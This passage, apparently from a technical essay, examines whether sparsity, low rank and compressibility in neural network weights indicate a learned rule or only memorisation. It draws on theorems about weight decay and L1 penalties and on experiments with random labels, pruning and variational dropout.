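The same limit carries over to a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output,

$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{H} v_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_k\cdot x),$$

even if the penalty is ordinary weight decay. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, prove this in two steps. The first applies the inequality for a product of two weights, $\tfrac12(a^2+b^2)\ge|ab|$, to each hidden neuron, with $a=\|u_k\|$ and $b=v_k$. Rescaling the neuron can always make the two sides equal without changing the function. At its minimum, the L2 penalty therefore equals $\lambda\sum_k|v_k|\,\|u_k\|$. The second step is to rescale again so that every $u_k$ has length 1. What remains is $\lambda\sum_k|v_k|$, an L1 penalty on the output weights. The equivalence holds for a true L2 penalty and so does not carry over directly to AdamW.

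With the input weights held fixed, the network is a linear regression on the outputs of its hidden neurons. Neuron $k$ supplies a column of $n$ numbers, $\mathrm{ReLU}(u_k\cdot x_i)$ for each training input $x_i$. If more than $n$ neurons are active, their columns are linearly dependent, and we can shift the output weights as before until one reaches zero. The network's outputs stay the same on the training examples but change between them.

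Published limits on the number of active neurons differ slightly. Rosset, Swirszcz and colleagues (2007), in *L1 Regularization in Infinite Dimensional Feature Spaces*, proved that the L1 penalty still gives sparse solutions when there are infinitely many features. Neyshabur and colleagues treat every possible neuron as a feature and get their limit of $n+1$ active neurons from this work. Parhi and Nowak (2020), in *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*, give the network a skip connection, which is an unpenalised linear function of the $d$ inputs. Some optimum then has at most $n-(d+1)$ active neurons, because the skip connection's $d+1$ weights help fit the data.

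### A hundred random labels

Suppose we train a network with 10,000 hidden neurons on 100 examples with random labels. Even 100 neurons can fit any labels on 100 distinct inputs, so with a weak enough penalty the optimum fits the labels closely. By the $n+1$ limit, some optimum has at most 101 active neurons. The other 9,899, or about 99%, have only zero weights. If each neuron has 50 input weights, a bias and an output weight, at most 5,252 of the network's 520,000 weights are nonzero. The network has learned no rule, so all of these zeros come from the penalty.

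The share of zeros depends mostly on the width of the network. With random labels, a network with 1,000 hidden neurons is guaranteed at least about 90% zeros, and one with 100,000 at least about 99.9%. If the labels instead followed a rule that three neurons could compute, a 10,000-neuron network that used only those three would have 99.97% zeros. A network of that size is guaranteed about 99% even with random labels, which could easily be mistaken for a sign that it had learned such a rule.

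A network can memorise 100 labels with fewer than 100 neurons. *Global Minimizers of $\ell^p$-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2025) cites a construction by Bubeck and colleagues that needs only $4\lceil n/d\rceil$ neurons for $n$ examples with $d$ inputs each. It requires the inputs to be in general position, which random inputs are with probability one. For 100 examples with 50 inputs each, the construction needs eight neurons. However, a network with the fewest neurons may need large weights, so weight decay won't necessarily lead to it.

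### Ties between sparse and dense solutions

The result for weight decay guarantees one sparse optimum, but there may be others with many more neurons. Nakhleh and Nowak use a small dataset with one input and six points: (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (3, 0). Two functions that pass through all six are

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2),$$
$$g(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2).$$

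$f$ rises to a peak between the two middle points, while $g$ is flat there. If biases are not penalized, the penalty $\sum_k|v_ku_k|$ is $1+2+1=4$ for $f$ and $1+1+1+1=4$ for $g$. Both are optimal, although $g$ uses one more neuron. The total also stays at 4 if the bend at the top is split among any number of neurons placed symmetrically between 0 and 1. So a network can be at a global optimum of weight decay and have hardly any zeros.

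Nakhleh and Nowak break such ties by penalising $|v_ku_k|^p$ with $p<1$. For $p=\frac12$, the penalty is $1+\sqrt2+1\approx3.41$ for $f$ and still 4 for $g$. More generally, if the output weights can move along a direction that leaves the predictions unchanged, a small move one way or the other must lower the penalty, because $|t|^p$ curves downwards on either side of zero. They conclude that every optimum has at most $n$ active neurons, for any number of inputs. They also prove that once $p$ is small enough, every optimum has the fewest nonzero input weights and biases of any network that fits the data. How small $p$ has to be depends on the data, and their proof gives no efficient way to compute it.

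An ordinary L1 penalty on both layers has a similar effect. Writing $\|u_k\|_1$ for the sum of the absolute values of a neuron's input weights, bias included, we get

$$|v_k|+\|u_k\|_1\;\ge\;2\sqrt{|v_k|\,\|u_k\|_1},$$

and rescaling the neuron again makes the two sides equal. The penalty on each neuron therefore grows like a square root, as it does for $p=\frac12$, and the same argument rules out any optimum with more than $n$ active neurons. In the example with 100 random labels, weight decay guarantees that some optimum has about 99% of its neurons at zero. With an L1 penalty on all the weights, every global optimum does.

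### What training finds

These theorems describe the lowest points of the penalised loss, which training may not reach. Even when SGD with weight decay is heading for a sparse optimum, it doesn't get to exact zeros in a finite number of steps. For a neuron with $|v|=\|u\|$ and size $m=|v|\,\|u\|$, a small training step gives approximately

$$m\leftarrow\bigl(1-2\eta(\lambda+s)\bigr)\,m,$$

where $s$ is the slope of the loss with respect to $m$. A neuron whose growth would lower the loss too slowly to pay for the penalty ($s>-\lambda$) shrinks by a fraction at each step, so one still needs a threshold to count it as gone. *PathProx* (2022) replaces the weight decay step with soft thresholding of whole neurons, and reports that training then converges much faster to the sparse solutions it shares with standard weight decay.

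Nakhleh and Nowak tested their penalties with a similar thresholding method. They trained networks with 80 hidden neurons on the six-point dataset for 100,000 epochs. With $p=0.4$, training reached the three-neuron solution $f$. With $p=0.7$, it came close but left one small extra neuron, even though $f$ is the only optimum for that penalty as well. So training can miss the global optimum even with six data points.

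They also trained networks with 100 hidden neurons on ten random points in 50 dimensions with random labels, so there was no rule to learn. With $p=0.4$, $0.7$ or $1$, the networks ended with at most 20 nonzero input weights out of about 5,000. Networks trained with AdamW's weight decay or with no penalty were far less sparse. These labels were particularly easy to memorise, because a linear function can fit ten random points in 50 dimensions, and two ReLU neurons can compute any linear function.

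The theorems also cover only networks with one hidden layer, and most cover only a single output. Nakhleh and Nowak leave deeper networks and several outputs to future work. Neyshabur and colleagues extend their equivalence to several outputs by replacing $|v_k|$ with the length of the neuron's vector of output weights. The linear-dependence argument then allows up to $n$ active neurons for each output, because every neuron now contributes one number for each combination of example and output.

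Also, the limit guarantees zeros only if the network has more neurons than the limit allows. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 had 512 ReLU units, 113 outputs and about 3,830 training pairs. Even if the theorem applied to transformers, it would allow about 433,000 active units, so it would not guarantee any zeros.

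## How compressible is a dense network that has only memorised?

A network that has memorised random labels cannot compress to fewer bits than the labels themselves need. Given the training inputs, anyone can run the compressed network and read off the labels, so two different lists of labels need two different files. With $n$ labels drawn at random from $p$ classes there are $p^n = 2^{n\log_2 p}$ possible lists, but fewer than $2^L$ files are shorter than $L$ bits. So for fewer than one list in a million can any compressor produce a file more than 20 bits shorter than

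$$n\log_2 p.$$

For random labels on the 3,830 training pairs of addition modulo 113, this gives the 26,000 bits mentioned earlier. The raw weights of the transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained take up 7.2 million bits, so if it memorised those labels, it could in principle be compressed more than 270-fold without containing any algorithm. A network that has learned to add can be compressed to fewer than 26,000 bits.

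Measured purely by description length, a memoriser can always get close to the bound. If training is deterministic once the random seed is fixed, a program containing the training script, the seed and the list of labels can repeat the run and print the exact weights. With a three-kilobyte script, the program is about 50,000 bits long, less than 1% of 7.2 million bits. This works for a network of any width, with or without a penalty.

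If the training labels follow a rule, the program that reruns training can compute them instead of storing them, which makes it 26,000 bits shorter. It can also stop after the network has memorised its training pairs but before it generalises, so the weights at that point have a description about as short as the final ones. The counting bound therefore doesn't apply when the labels follow a rule, and description length in the strict sense cannot distinguish a network that has found the rule from one that has only memorised. The rise and fall that DeMoss and colleagues measured during grokking must come from the patterns in the weights that their compressor could exploit.

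### Memorising with weight decay switched on

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that ordinary image classifiers can memorise completely random labels. Zhang and colleagues randomly labelled the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 and trained the networks without changing the training settings. Training took longer, but only by a small constant factor. Most of these runs used no weight decay, but they repeated some with each network's default amount. They also tested random labels on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

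| Network and dataset | Random labels fitted, no weight decay | Random labels fitted, weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional), CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% |
| AlexNet (convolutional), CIFAR-10 | 99.82% | failed to converge |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 99.34% | 99.21% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 95.20% | 87.81% |

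A network can usually still memorise its training data under weight decay of ordinary strength, though AlexNet is an exception. The drop on ImageNet is harder to interpret, because the network fitted more of the random labels (91.18%) when Zhang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training, to the weight decay. They had not tuned any settings for random labels, so some of the differences may have little to do with how much a network can memorise under a penalty.

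By the counting bound, the CIFAR-10 Inception network, which has 1.65 million weights, could be compressed about 300-fold and still keep every random label. It is unknown how far weight decay moved the network towards that limit, because "Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" reports only accuracy for these runs, not the norm, rank or compressed size of the weights.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a small network can memorise anything, and their construction happens to settle how low the rank of a memoriser can go. For $n$ distinct inputs of $d$ numbers each, they use a network with one hidden layer,

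$$c(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a\cdot x-b_j),$$

in which all $n$ hidden neurons share the same input weights $a$. First, choose $a$ so that the training inputs all land at different points $z_i=a\cdot x_i$ on a line, and number them from left to right. Next, place the thresholds between them, so that $b_1<z_1<b_2<z_2<\dots<b_n<z_n$. The first input then activates only the first neuron, and its label fixes $w_1$. The second input activates the first two neurons, and since we already know $w_1$, its label fixes $w_2$. Continuing to the right fits all $n$ labels, whatever they are, with $2n+d$ numbers in total.

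The first layer's weight matrix has $n$ identical rows and the output layer's has a single row, so both have rank 1. A network can therefore memorise any number of random labels with weight matrices of the lowest nonzero rank. The thresholds and output weights store the labels.

However, this memoriser has a large weight norm. If 1,000 inputs are spread evenly over an interval of length 1, the function has to rise with a slope of about 1,000 wherever a label of 1 follows a label of 0. That takes output weights of a similar size, and they grow as we add more labels. So weight decay would push training away from this solution even though its rank is low.

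### Shuffled labels and intrinsic dimension

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, measured how few numbers a network needs to fit true or random labels. Instead of compressing a network after training, they restricted the directions in which it could train. For a network with $D$ weights, they drew a random starting point $\theta_0$ and a random matrix $P$ with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, froze both, and trained only the $d$ numbers in $\phi$:

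$$\theta=\theta_0+P\phi.$$

Random seeds are enough to regenerate $\theta_0$ and $P$, so a file needs to hold only the seeds and $\phi$. Li and colleagues raised $d$ until the network reached 90% of the accuracy of a normally trained one, and called that value the intrinsic dimension.

They illustrate the idea with 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100, where the first group has to sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These ten conditions leave 990 directions in which a solution can move and still be a solution. A random ten-dimensional subspace is just large enough to meet the set of solutions, and training in random subspaces first succeeded at $d=10$. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines the intrinsic dimension of a set of solutions as the smallest dimension at which a random plane meets the set with probability one.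 The measured values can be higher, because training may miss a solution that the subspace contains.

The main experiments used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. When the labels were shuffled, Li and colleagues measured accuracy on the training images, because no network can predict random labels on new ones. When the pixels were shuffled, they applied the same random rearrangement to every image. LeNet is a small convolutional network.

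| Network | Data | Weights | Intrinsic dimension | Weights per trained number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 2 hidden layers | True labels | 199,210 | 750 | 266 |
| Fully connected, 5 hidden layers | True labels | 959,610 | 750 | 1,279 |
| Fully connected, 5 hidden layers | Shuffled labels | 959,610 | 190,000 | 5 |
| LeNet | True labels | 44,426 | 290 | 153 |
| LeNet | Shuffled pixels | 44,426 | 1,400 | 32 |

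The same five-layer network needed about 250 times as many numbers for shuffled labels as for true ones. By this measure, a network that memorises is far less compressible than one that learns the regularities of handwriting.

To compare these figures with the counting bound, we have to allow for errors, since the network needed to fit only about 90% of the labels. If it gets a share $e$ of them wrong, we can restore the full list by adding a list of corrections. The corrections take at most about $H(e)+e\log_2(p-1)$ bits per label, where $H(e)=-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$ covers which labels are wrong and the second term covers what they should be. The network must hold the rest, which is at least

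$$n\left[\log_2 p-H(e)-e\log_2(p-1)\right].$$

For 50,000 labels, ten classes and $e=0.1$, this comes to 2.54 bits per label, or about 127,000 bits. The memoriser's 190,000 numbers take 6.1 million bits at 32 bits each, about 48 times the bound. Rounding the numbers would narrow the gap, and Li and colleagues note that one could combine the two methods. They also found that the memoriser used fewer numbers per label as the number of labels grew, reaching 3.8 on the full training set. They suggest that the network builds shared machinery that helps it store many labels at once.

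With true labels, the 750 numbers take 24,000 bits, less than a fifth of what 50,000 random labels would need. That is too few to store the labels one by one, so the network must have used some regularity in them. Its accuracy on new images shows this more directly. But neither fact shows that it uses a clean algorithm, and nobody has extracted a short digit-recognition procedure from those weights.

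The size of the compressed network relative to the bound is therefore more informative than the compression ratio. With true labels, the ratio rises from 266 to 1,279 between the first two rows of the table only because the second network is larger. Across 20 fully connected networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 24, the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. Li and colleagues conclude that each extra weight adds one more redundant direction. They did not repeat this comparison with shuffled labels, but if the same holds for them, a network with about 240 million weights could memorise the shuffled digits and still reach a ratio of 1,279.

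A high intrinsic dimension doesn't prove memorisation either. Shuffling the pixels raised LeNet's intrinsic dimension from 290 to 1,400, although the labels remained just as predictable from the image. Convolutional layers detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, and shuffling breaks up those patterns. Fully connected networks make no use of which pixels are neighbours, and their intrinsic dimension stayed at 750. So how well a network compresses depends both on whether there is a rule to learn and on how well the architecture suits it.

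This compression need not be visible in the weight matrices. Every weight in these networks is the sum of a random starting value and a random linear combination of the trained numbers. If $P$ is dense, the matrices have full rank and essentially no zeros, even when 750 numbers and two seeds describe all 959,610 weights.

### Ranks without a penalty

Yunis found a higher effective rank (without the exponential) under random labels, using ordinary training. Whether this result is evidence for or against the rule depends on the weight decay in those runs.

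He trained three networks. The first was a four-layer fully connected network, trained on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs with a constant step size of 0.001. The second was VGG, a convolutional network, also trained on CIFAR-10. Neither used weight decay. The third was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, trained on speech recognition. He seems to have kept the AdamW weight decay of 0.1 from his other speech experiments, and the LSTM never completely fitted its random labels.

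The fully connected network reached zero training error on both true and random labels. Its inner layers had a low effective rank with true labels and a much higher one with random labels. VGG showed the same difference, but less clearly. Neither network was trained with a penalty, so weight decay cannot explain why the true labels gave lower ranks. This is the best evidence so far that regularity in the labels lowers rank even without a penalty.

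The regularity in CIFAR-10 lies in what cats and lorries look like, however, so these runs provide little evidence about clean algorithms. Yunis also presents the ranks only as plots. Random labels take longer to fit, so a network trained on them keeps getting large gradients for more of the run, and some of the difference in rank may therefore reflect how far the weights moved.

Yunis suggests that structure shared by images of the same class might explain the lower ranks. A rough calculation for the start of training supports this. Suppose a hidden feature is either +1 or −1 and has a correlation of 0.1 with membership of a class. Over 50,000 examples, the gradient contributions to the weight connecting the feature to that class add up to about 5,000 units. If the labels are random, the contributions mostly cancel and leave about $\sqrt{50{,}000}\approx 224$. True labels therefore produce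 large updates in a few directions from the start, which makes a few singular values dominate. With random labels, no direction receives such large updates, and the network has to fit each example using whatever distinguishes it from the others.

There was also a difference in how neighbouring layers fit together. Let $u_j$ be the direction in which one layer produces its $j$-th strongest output, and $v'_j$ the direction in which the next layer responds $j$-th most strongly to its input. Yunis measures their alignment as

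$$|u_j\cdot v'_j|,$$

which is 1 if the two directions coincide and close to zero for unrelated directions in a wide layer. Under true labels, the middle layers became aligned and stayed that way. Under random labels, alignment appeared early in training and then faded. Alignment might look like a better sign of a learned rule than low rank, since weight decay doesn't penalise its absence. But in a separate experiment with ordinary labels, Yunis found particularly strong alignment in a transformer with very high weight decay, so a penalty may be able to produce it too.

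High ranks under random labels are consistent with the rank bound of Galanti and colleagues, which holds for any labels. The bound requires weight decay, and two of these networks had none. Even with the small weight decay of 0.0001 that Yunis used for VGG elsewhere, the bound would allow ranks in the millions. Real layers have ranks in the hundreds or thousands, so the data can change a layer's rank substantially while leaving it far below the bound.

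None of these experiments swept weight decay on fully random labels and measured compressibility at each strength. Zhang and colleagues switched weight decay on and off but looked only at accuracy. Yunis swept it from zero to strengths at which the weights collapsed, but on ordinary labels. Li and colleagues varied the number of trainable dimensions instead of a penalty. It is therefore unclear how far weight decay can lower the rank of a dense network before the network stops fitting some of its random labels.

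### Partly random labels and a low-rank penalty

The noisy-label experiments in *Spectral Weight Decay* come closest to such a sweep, since they combine a nuclear-norm penalty, which favours low rank, with up to 60% random labels.

For the tests on MNIST, a fully connected network with 15 million weights and a recurrent network of the GRU type trained on 3,000 digits for 60 epochs. BERT trained for 25 epochs on several text-classification datasets, including news articles (AG News) and encyclopedia entries (DBpedia). With BERT, both penalties pulled the weights towards their pretrained values instead of towards zero. At 60% random labels, the accuracy on correctly labelled test data was:

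| | No penalty | L2 penalty | Nuclear-norm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 45.7% | 45.8% | 63.6% |
| GRU, MNIST | 51.7% | 51.2% | 65.6% |
| BERT, AG News | 44.1% | 78.4% | 81.1% |
| BERT, DBpedia | 73.7% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

On MNIST, the L2 penalty made almost no difference, even though the experimenters had chosen its strength to give the best accuracy on clean validation data. The nuclear-norm penalty raised accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points. On BERT, the L2 penalty gave most of the improvement, possibly because the pretrained weights already encode useful features of the text. A network could then learn the true categories without changing those weights much, while memorising individual wrong labels would take larger changes.

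*Spectral Weight Decay* attributes these gains to less memorisation, which is plausible because a network that has fitted many wrong labels tends to make mistakes on similar test examples. But for these runs it doesn't report the share of wrong labels that the networks fitted or the rank of their weights. It also compares the penalties at only one tuned strength each, so it doesn't show that memorisation falls steadily as the penalty grows.

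It also suggests that a low effective rank limits the capacity available for memorising. This is hard to accept for the MNIST networks, at least if capacity means room to store labels. Three thousand labels from ten classes take about 10,000 bits, and the fully connected network has 480 million bits. Even at rank 10, one of its 2,048 × 2,048 matrices would have about 41,000 free numbers, or more than 13 per label. In the construction by Zhang and colleagues, matrices of rank 1 are enough to memorise any set of labels, as long as the weights can be large.

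A more likely explanation is that the penalty slows memorisation or makes it harder. The nuclear norm grows with the size of the weights as well as with their rank, so it also penalises the large weights that a low-rank memoriser may need. Every run stopped after a fixed number of epochs, so some of the penalised networks might have fitted the wrong labels with more training.

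## Can a sparse network fit random labels?

Because a penalty limits the number of active neurons, a wide enough network with one hidden layer can memorise random labels with almost all of its weights at zero.

Most experiments on this question prune the network instead of using a sparsity penalty. The experimenter decides how many weights to keep and sets the others to zero. Pruning limits only the number of nonzero weights, so the remaining ones can grow as large as needed to fit the labels. An L1 penalty also shrinks the remaining weights, and how many remain depends partly on the labels. Pruning experiments therefore measure how many zeros a network can have and still memorise its labels, rather than how many zeros a penalty would produce.

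### A LeNet with 1% of its weights

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, prune a network before training it. They multiply each weight $w_j$ by a switch $c_j$, which is 1 if the weight stays and 0 if it goes, and calculate how strongly the loss reacts when they turn the switch down slightly from 1. By the chain rule, this gives each weight the score

$$s_j \;\propto\; \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_j}\right| = \left|w_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}\right|.$$

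They keep the weights with the highest scores and train only those. The pattern of kept and removed weights is called the mask.

One test on random labels used MNIST and LeNet-5-Caffe, a convolutional network with 431,000 weights. The researchers used 100 images to score the weights, removed 99% of the weights and trained the remaining 4,310. With true labels, the pruned network misclassified 1.1% of the test images, compared with 0.9% for the full network. With shuffled labels, the full network reached a very low training loss, even with an L2 penalty, but the pruned network failed to fit the labels.

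Lee and colleagues suggest that the pruned network had too little capacity for random labels, and the counting bound confirms it. They trained on 54,000 images, 90% of MNIST's training set, and random labels from ten classes for that many images take about 179,000 bits to store. At 32 bits each, the network's 4,310 weights hold only 138,000 bits, so no training method could have made them fit every label.

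The comparison is also biased because the mask was computed from the true labels, even for the run with random labels. Such a mask favours connections that help tell digits apart. When Lee and colleagues computed a mask for a fully connected network from images of a single digit, the surviving first-layer connections traced the shape of that digit. Memorising random labels may require different connections, such as those that respond to quirks of individual images.

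This bias cannot have changed the outcome at 99% sparsity. There are about $2^{35{,}000}$ ways to choose 4,310 weights out of 431,000, so even the best possible mask for the random labels could have added only 35,000 bits, for a total of 173,000, which would still have been too small. The bias could matter more at lower sparsity. Lee and colleagues found that the training loss on random labels fell as they kept more weights, but with a mask chosen for those labels, fewer weights might have been enough.

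The limit also depends on the number of labels. If the mask contains no information about them, storing 54,000 random labels takes at least 5,606 weights at 32 bits each, which caps the sparsity of this LeNet at 98.7%. For 1,000 labels, 104 weights could in principle be enough, which raises the cap to about 99.97%. Trained networks use their weights much less efficiently, so they will fail to memorise the labels at lower sparsity than these caps.

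### A few random labels among many true ones

*AC/DC* (Peste, Iofinova and colleagues, 2021) tracks memorisation in a network that alternates between dense and sparse training. At the start of each sparse phase, the method keeps only the largest weights in the whole network and sets the rest to zero. The removed weights stay at zero until the next dense phase, when all the weights can change again.

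In one experiment, ResNet20, an image classifier with about 270,000 weights, was trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels on 1,000 of the 50,000 training images. An ordinary dense network first classified at least 70% of these 1,000 images by their true labels, then quickly memorised the random labels once the training schedule reduced the step size.

Networks with 50% or 75% sparsity behaved much like the dense one. At 90% and 95% sparsity, the network memorised the random labels during the dense phases, but during the sparse phases it classified most of the relabelled images by their true labels, which it had never seen in training.

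It is easier to compare these networks with the LeNet if we count how many weights remain for each training image:

| Network and labels | Sparsity | Weights per training image | Does it fit the random labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5-Caffe, all random | 0% | 8.0 | Yes |
| LeNet-5-Caffe, all random | 99% | 0.08 | No |
| ResNet20, 2% random | 50% | 2.7 | Yes, like the dense network |
| ResNet20, 2% random | 75% | 1.4 | Yes, like the dense network |
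| ResNet20, 2% random | 90% | 0.54 | Mostly not, in sparse phases |
| ResNet20, 2% random | 95% | 0.27 | Mostly not, in sparse phases |

The counting bound doesn't explain the ResNet20 results. A thousand random labels take only about 3,300 bits, and even at 95% sparsity the network has 13,500 weights, or 432,000 bits. But those weights also have to classify the other 49,000 images. When weights are scarce, using them for features that many images share probably lowers the training loss more than using them to memorise individual random labels. A sparse network can therefore stop memorising long before it reaches the counting bound.

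The result also depends on data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images). With augmentation, even the dense network fitted only slightly more than 60% of the random labels. Sparser networks fitted fewer, and at 90% and 95% sparsity they classified almost 90% of the relabelled images by their true labels. So a network may fail to memorise random labels because of augmentation, and not only because it has too few weights.

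### Test accuracy as the zeros increase

He, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Double Descent*, gave wrong labels to a much larger share of the training images (20%, 40% or 80%). They trained a fully connected network on MNIST and the larger classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. In their main experiments they pruned the trained network in rounds, each time removing the 20% of remaining weights closest to zero, resetting the others to their values from near the start of training, and training again. About ten rounds remove 90% of the weights, and 21 remove 99%.

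One might expect pruning to reduce overfitting steadily. Instead, test accuracy fell, then rose, and finally fell again as sparsity increased. He and colleagues divide the curve into four phases:

- **Light:** the network has so many weights to spare that it performs about as well as the dense one on both training and test images.
- **Critical:** it can only just fit its training labels, and test accuracy falls to a low point.
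- **Sweet:** it no longer fits all the training labels, and test accuracy rises well above that low point.
- **Collapsed:** it has too few weights even for the true pattern, and accuracy falls on both training and test images.

In the Light phase, then, a sparse network can memorise wrong labels about as well as a dense one. In the Critical phase, it still fits most of them but generalises worse than the dense network. One would have to measure test accuracy to detect this, because neither the zero weights nor the close fit to the training labels would reveal it.

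With more wrong labels, the Critical phase came at lower sparsity. This is what we should expect if the network has to store the wrong labels individually. If each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other nine classes, then recording which of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels are wrong, and what they have become, takes the following amounts:

| Wrong labels | Bits to memorise |
|---|---|
| 20% | 68,000 |
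| 40% | 112,000 |
| 80% | 163,000 |

A network that has to memorise more bits needs more nonzero weights. The Sweet phase generally moved to higher sparsity as the share of wrong labels grew, because undoing the damage from memorising them took more pruning.

He and colleagues found the same pattern when they chose which weights to remove in other ways, including at random. They did not see it when all the labels were correct. They note that the Critical phase often covers only a narrow range of sparsities, so studies that test just a few levels could miss it.

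Under label noise, the Sweet phase generally lies above 90% sparsity. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so it keeps about 22 weights per CIFAR training image at 90% sparsity and about two at 99%. The number of weights per image at which memorisation breaks down can therefore differ a good deal between networks. The counting bound does not rule out memorisation at 99% sparsity, because 1% of ResNet-18's weights hold about 3.5 million bits.

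Training itself may partly limit how well a sparse network fits random labels. He and colleagues observed that test accuracy tends to be higher when the weights end up closer to their starting values, and they suggest that pruning at high sparsity keeps the weights near those values. This relationship was clear on MNIST but weaker on CIFAR, where rescaling the weights can change the distance without changing the network's function. When they restored the pruned weights and continued training with a small step size, the networks overfitted badly. So the sparse solutions were not stable in the dense network, and the networks avoided fitting the wrong labels only while the pruned weights stayed at zero.

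### How a mask can store labels

Two networks with equally many nonzero weights may differ in how much they can memorise, because the positions of the zeros can also hold information. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, define an effective parameter count that takes this into account. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it is

$$p_{\text{eff}} \approx k + I(m;D),$$

where $k$ is the expected number of weights that remain and $I(m;D)$ is the mutual information between the mask $m$ and the training data $D$, that is, how many bits the mask reveals about the data. A mask chosen without looking at the data adds nothing. At most, a mask that keeps $k$ of $N$ weights can add

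$$\log_2\binom{N}{k}$$

bits. For a network with a million weights, this gives:

| Sparsity | Weights kept | Most bits the mask can hold | Bits per kept weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 100,000 | 469,000 | 4.7 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 81,000 | 8.1 |

The sparser the network, the more information each remaining weight's position can carry. A compressed file has to record these positions as well as the weights' values. If a network is 99% sparse and rounding leaves four bits per weight, the positions can take up twice as much space as the values.

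Kumar and colleagues prove that a network with few effective parameters can fit noisy labels more closely than the noise level only if its output changes steeply with its input. With $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each and $p_{\text{eff}}$ effective parameters, the steepness must be at least proportional to $\sqrt{nd/p_{\text{eff}}}$. The theorem allows a sparse network to memorise its training data only if the network computes a steep function or its mask contains a lot of information about that data.

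A pruning mask can store an entire list of random labels without any weights being trained. One construction uses a network with a single hidden layer of random neurons that never change. For each training example, pruning keeps one neuron that responds to that example and to none of the others. If the fixed output weights include both signs, pruning can keep a neuron that gives the right label, so $n$ neurons memorise $n$ random labels. To make sure that a suitable neuron exists for every example, the construction starts with a number of neurons that grows exponentially with $nd$, so it could not be built in practice.

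Kumar and colleagues compared masks chosen before training with masks that depend on trained weights. The first group included masks from SNIP and from SynFlow, which doesn't use the data at all. The second came from iterative magnitude pruning, which repeatedly trains the network, removes the smallest weights and resets the rest to earlier values, and from a simpler method that prunes weights by size after training. At the same sparsity, networks with masks from iterative magnitude pruning memorised more of the noisy training data than networks with masks chosen before training.

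The cleanest of these tests used a network with two hidden layers and 30 random points in 30 dimensions, each with a random label of +1 or −1. The results are averages over 250 networks and datasets. Thirty labels take 30 bits, which could easily fit in a mask, so the test shows that masks can matter but not how much they would help with thousands of labels. A larger test used noisy photographs of clothing from FashionMNIST with their true labels. A network could fit part of that data by learning what the clothes look like, so this test does not isolate memorisation.

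These experiments also don't establish that information in the mask caused the difference. Pruning after training may choose connections that are easier to train. Kumar and colleagues directly estimated the mutual information only in networks with 21 parameters trained on six examples. The masks that depended on training contained more information in those networks, but Kumar and colleagues doubt that such small networks are representative, because at high sparsity pruning had removed every weight from some layers.

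*Sparse Double Descent* offers some indirect support. When He and colleagues kept the mask but drew new random starting weights, both the Critical and the Sweet phase moved to lower sparsity. A network with the same zeros thus stopped fitting the wrong labels at a lower sparsity if it lost its original starting values. Any help the mask gave with memorisation seems to have depended partly on the particular weights it was chosen for.

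SNIP's masks can contain much less information about the labels. Even if Lee and colleagues had computed their mask from random labels, the 100 labels in the batch could have supplied at most 332 bits. It would be fairer to test a sparse network's ability to memorise by choosing the mask after training on all the random labels.

### Zeros chosen by a penalty

The experiment closest to a sparsity penalty comes from Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017), in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*. Their method adds random noise to every weight during training and adjusts the amount of noise for each weight separately:

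$$w = \theta\,(1+\sqrt{\alpha}\,\varepsilon),$$

where $\theta$ is the weight's average value, $\varepsilon$ is a standard normal random number and $\alpha$ sets the noise. The objective rewards the network for fitting the labels and charges it for each weight. The charge doesn't depend on the labels, and it falls as the noise grows. From the approximation that Molchanov and colleagues use, we can work it out:

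| Noise level $\alpha$ | Charge per weight |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.94 |
| 1 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.03 |
| infinite | 0 |

A weight that contributes little therefore becomes noisier. Training also drives $\theta$ towards zero, because the noise would otherwise spoil the predictions. At test time, Molchanov and colleagues set every weight with $\alpha$ above about 20 to zero.

"Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks" reports experiments with random labels, using a fully connected network on MNIST and convolutional networks similar to VGG on CIFAR-10. With ordinary dropout, these networks fitted the random labels. With sparse variational dropout, training removed every weight, and the network gave the same prediction for every image. Measured by its share of zeros, this network is as compressible as possible, although it has learned no algorithm and memorised nothing. With true labels,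 the same method removed about 98.5% of the weights of a fully connected network on MNIST, so the network that learned less had a higher share of zeros.

Starting from random weights could partly explain this result, because the method often removes weights before they have learned anything useful, even when the labels are true. So Molchanov and colleagues also trained a network on the random labels in the ordinary way and then continued with their method. The method preserved the memorised solution, even though its objective was worse than that of the network with no weights.

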